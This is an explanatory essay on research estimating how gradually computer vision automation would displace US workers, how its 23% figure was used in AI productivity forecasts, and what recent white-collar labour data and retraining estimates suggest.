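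Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm business, so losing 6–8% of that pay a year would remove about 0.1% of all pay. Vision systems alone could therefore hardly cause mass unemployment, even if the comparison has flaws. But the authors go further by arguing that losses would be slower than ordinary job destruction even within vision work, and they expect similar economics for other kinds of AI that firms have to customise.

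### An initial shock, then a slower spread

The comparison covers only tasks that become cost-effective to automate after the starting year. It leaves out the tasks that firms could already save money by automating, which account for 23% of pay for vision tasks. Svanberg and her coauthors expect a significant shock to the labour market as firms automate this backlog.

Thompson and Fleming describe two phases of automation in their Brookings summary. Firms start with the backlog, mainly in large organisations where many well-paid people do the same task. Automation then slows, because firms can automate each further task only once systems get cheaper or more firms share them. This later phase reaches smaller firms and lower-paid work.

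The authors don't estimate how long the first phase will last, although the size of the shock depends on it. If firms cleared the backlog in one year, they would remove 23% of vision-task pay, about twice the 11% benchmark. If costs were also halving every year, firms would have to spread the backlog over nearly six years to keep the combined loss below 11%. (The six years is a calculation from the paper's results, using a loss of 7% a year from falling costs.)

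Immediate adoption is a cautious assumption for the second phase, since the authors expect firms to be slower in practice. But it doesn't fit well with leaving out the backlog, because firms that adopted immediately would also clear the backlog immediately. If firms adopt slowly, they will still be working through the backlog when new tasks become worth automating, and the two phases will overlap.

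The low yearly losses also depend on costs falling smoothly. If a general model suddenly made fine-tuning unnecessary, the share of vision-task pay that is cost-effective to automate could jump. Moving from the base case to the bare-bones scenario in one year would raise that share from 23% to 49%, and if firms automated immediately, 26% of vision-task pay would be lost that year. Firms rapidly sharing AI systems could have a similar effect, since a rise from 23% to 88% over five years would average 13 percentage points a year.

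### Lost tasks are not the same as lost jobs

The benchmark counts jobs, while the simulations measure the pay for tasks. Comparing them could make AI look more disruptive than it is, because most workers whose vision tasks disappear would still have other work to do. In the bakery illustration, a firm with 220 bakers that automated the ingredient checks would save as much work as about 13 bakers do. It could dismiss 13 people, but it could also give everyone more baking to do or hire fewer people as others leave.

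The benchmark could also make AI look less disruptive than it is. When one bakery closes and another opens, the statistics include both the jobs destroyed and the jobs created, but a baker can move to the new bakery with the same skills. If every large bakery automates the same check, that work doesn't reappear at another one. Losing 11% of jobs a year would be much more serious if the loss were permanent, so the 1.6% net growth in jobs is a stricter and probably better benchmark.

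Svanberg and her coauthors leave open whether job losses from AI would add to ordinary job destruction or replace part of it. They expect at least some increase but think much of the automation will happen where older technologies are already replacing workers. Thompson and Fleming call the level of disruption "ambiguous" for this reason. If the losses were entirely additional, a peak of 8% on top of the usual 11% would be a large change for people who do vision work.

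The authors also acknowledge that they leave out new tasks and augmentation, where AI helps people work instead of replacing them. They cite an IBM survey in which 83% of executives expected AI to augment workers rather than automate their work. In a study of AI start-ups they cite, 98% built products to enhance customers' capabilities and only 50% helped customers cut labour costs. Augmentation doesn't always protect jobs, though. If AI helps radiologists read scans faster, a hospital may need fewer of them unless it does more scans.

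In the paper's one test against actual unemployment, Svanberg and colleagues checked whether their measures of vision work and its cost could explain differences in unemployment risk between broad occupational groups from 2010 to 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, compared with less than 3% for most earlier exposure measures and 10.7% for the best of them. Few firms used AI in that decade, so the correlation probably reflects other features of these occupations as well. It is also little evidence of how quickly automation will spread.

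### What if several kinds of AI spread at once?

Computer vision affects little of the economy by itself, but firms are adopting language models and other AI at the same time. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that tasks substantially exposed to AI, including vision, account for about 20% of US pay. The table shows what would happen if the Svanberg paper's rates for vision tasks applied to all of these tasks. This illustrative calculation comes from neither paper.

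| Loss | Share of exposed pay | Share of all US pay if only vision tasks are affected | Share of all US pay if all exposed tasks are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year, with costs halving annually | 6–8% | 0.10–0.13% | 1.2–1.6% |
| Initial 23%, spread over five years | 4.6% a year | 0.07% a year | 0.9% a year |
| Initial 23%, all in one year | 23% | 0.4% | 4.6% |

With all exposed tasks included, the peak loss is about as large as pre-pandemic net job growth. If firms also cleared the backlog over five years, the total loss would exceed 2% of pay a year. That is still far below 11%, but it could reduce employment if workers didn't find enough new work.

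Automation could also be faster outside computer vision. Svanberg and her coauthors note that language models carry over to new settings better than vision models, and that firms often already have large stores of text, such as customer chats and emails. Both would make it cheaper to adapt a system to each firm. The authors still expect many language systems to need fine-tuning on specialised knowledge, such as details of a firm's products.

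### How the 23% entered growth forecasts

Economists have used the 23% figure to forecast how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu multiplied 23% by the 20% of pay that is exposed to AI, which gave 4.6% of the economy. He then multiplied this by an average cost saving of 14.4% and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.66% over ten years.

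Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share of vision tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. In the original paper, it is the share that was already worth automating. In his main forecast, he therefore assumes in effect that a decade of falling costs will not raise that share. He also applies a figure for vision to all AI, which he says is "not an innocuous step", but he had no other source for the number.

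Acemoglu does allow for falling costs in a separate check. If costs fall by 10% a year, he estimates a profitable share of up to 30% and a productivity gain of about 0.9%. Although 10% is the slowest of the three rates that Svanberg and colleagues simulated, Acemoglu calls it "quite aggressive" because of the cost of data and programming, the same bottleneck they describe.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, object to both the fixed share and the reliance on vision. They replace the 23% with a range of 23% to 80% and use 50% in their main forecast:

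0.60 (exposed tasks) × 0.50 (profitable share) × 0.40 (labour cost savings) × 0.57 (labour's share of costs) = 6.8% over ten years

That is about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The higher profitable share accounts for only about a doubling. With a share of 23%, the same formula would still give 0.31 points a year, mainly because Aghion and Bunel assume that AI affects three times as many tasks as Acemoglu does.

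Their figure of 50% after ten years probably allows too much for falling costs. They apply a 22% yearly fall in the price of computing to the scenarios by Svanberg and colleagues, in which the cost of the whole system falls. If data and engineering get cheaper more slowly than computing, the share will be below 50%.

Writers who repeated the number dropped some of these qualifications. An MIT Sloan article for general readers said that firms could profitably use AI for about a quarter of exposed tasks, or 5% of tasks across the economy. Even *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay that criticises the forecast, attributes to Svanberg and colleagues an estimate that 23% of all these exposed tasks can be profitably automated, although they made that estimate only for vision tasks.

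In both formulas, a lower profitable share means that AI takes over less work and productivity grows less. So a forecaster can't consistently use 23% to predict gradual job losses and 50% to predict rapid growth.

### What recent labour-market data show

The most striking recent figures concern people employers never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report found that the US has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

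The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. AI may be a cause of the missing jobs, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

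If AI works this way, the job destruction rate is a poor warning signal. A workplace that stays at 100 people because of AI, when it would otherwise have grown to 105, destroys no jobs by this measure. Employment could fall well short of its earlier path while job destruction stayed at its usual 11%.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that human resource executives say AI has mainly led companies to merge roles and avoid hiring. It finds some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers and reports 5.6% unemployment among new graduates in early 2026. But it considers the overall effects so far more nuanced than talk of an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse" suggests.

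AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* cites data compiled by The Economist showing that the US has added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs since late 2022. Routine clerical work has shrunk, while jobs that combine technical skill and judgement have grown. The overall gain seems to conflict with the 700,000 fall, probably because the two counts use different definitions of white-collar work. The Burning Glass figures cover only about 32 million jobs.

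None of this evidence directly tests a model of computer vision. In the model, most of the savings come from retail, health care, and transport and warehousing. The white-collar figures mostly concern office work, where language models matter more. A direct test would track how much time people spend on tasks such as inspecting products, and whether it falls first at the largest employers. The white-collar data are more useful for judging whether gradual displacement is a safe assumption for AI in general, and so far they fit a slow change better than a sudden collapse.

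Another argument for gradual change doesn't depend on the cost of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. On this view, even cheap and capable systems could take a long time to displace workers, because firms would have to reorganise around them.

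Electricity, for example, took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel say factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft, until small electric motors let each machine run separately in the 1910s. But a long delay doesn't guarantee that the change will be slow once it begins. Aghion and Bunel date the rise of machine learning to the 1990s, so they think a similar delay would bring large productivity effects within the next few years.

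### Is there time to retrain?

Thompson and Fleming recommend starting retraining programmes before workers lose their tasks, and aiming them first at people in large organisations, where automation is already cost-effective. They also want better data on displacement and turnover, and regular forecasts of which occupations will lose and gain jobs. Colleges could then train students for the work that will exist when they graduate.

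A more recent Brookings article, *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up*, finds that standard statistics can still miss jobs created by new technologies. Census surveys now track how many firms use AI, but those counts don't show which tasks people have stopped doing.

Even gradual displacement may require more retraining than the authors' conclusion suggests. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations, with a range of 6 million to 16 million, may need to change jobs over the next decade. This estimate covers all automation, not just vision systems. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certificates, which take time and money to get.

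Retraining for displaced workers also does little to help people who never got a first job. The Burning Glass researchers warn that young people could lose the chance to gain experience as AI takes over routine entry-level tasks. They wouldn't appear in layoff data, and they would need both courses and employers willing to train beginners.
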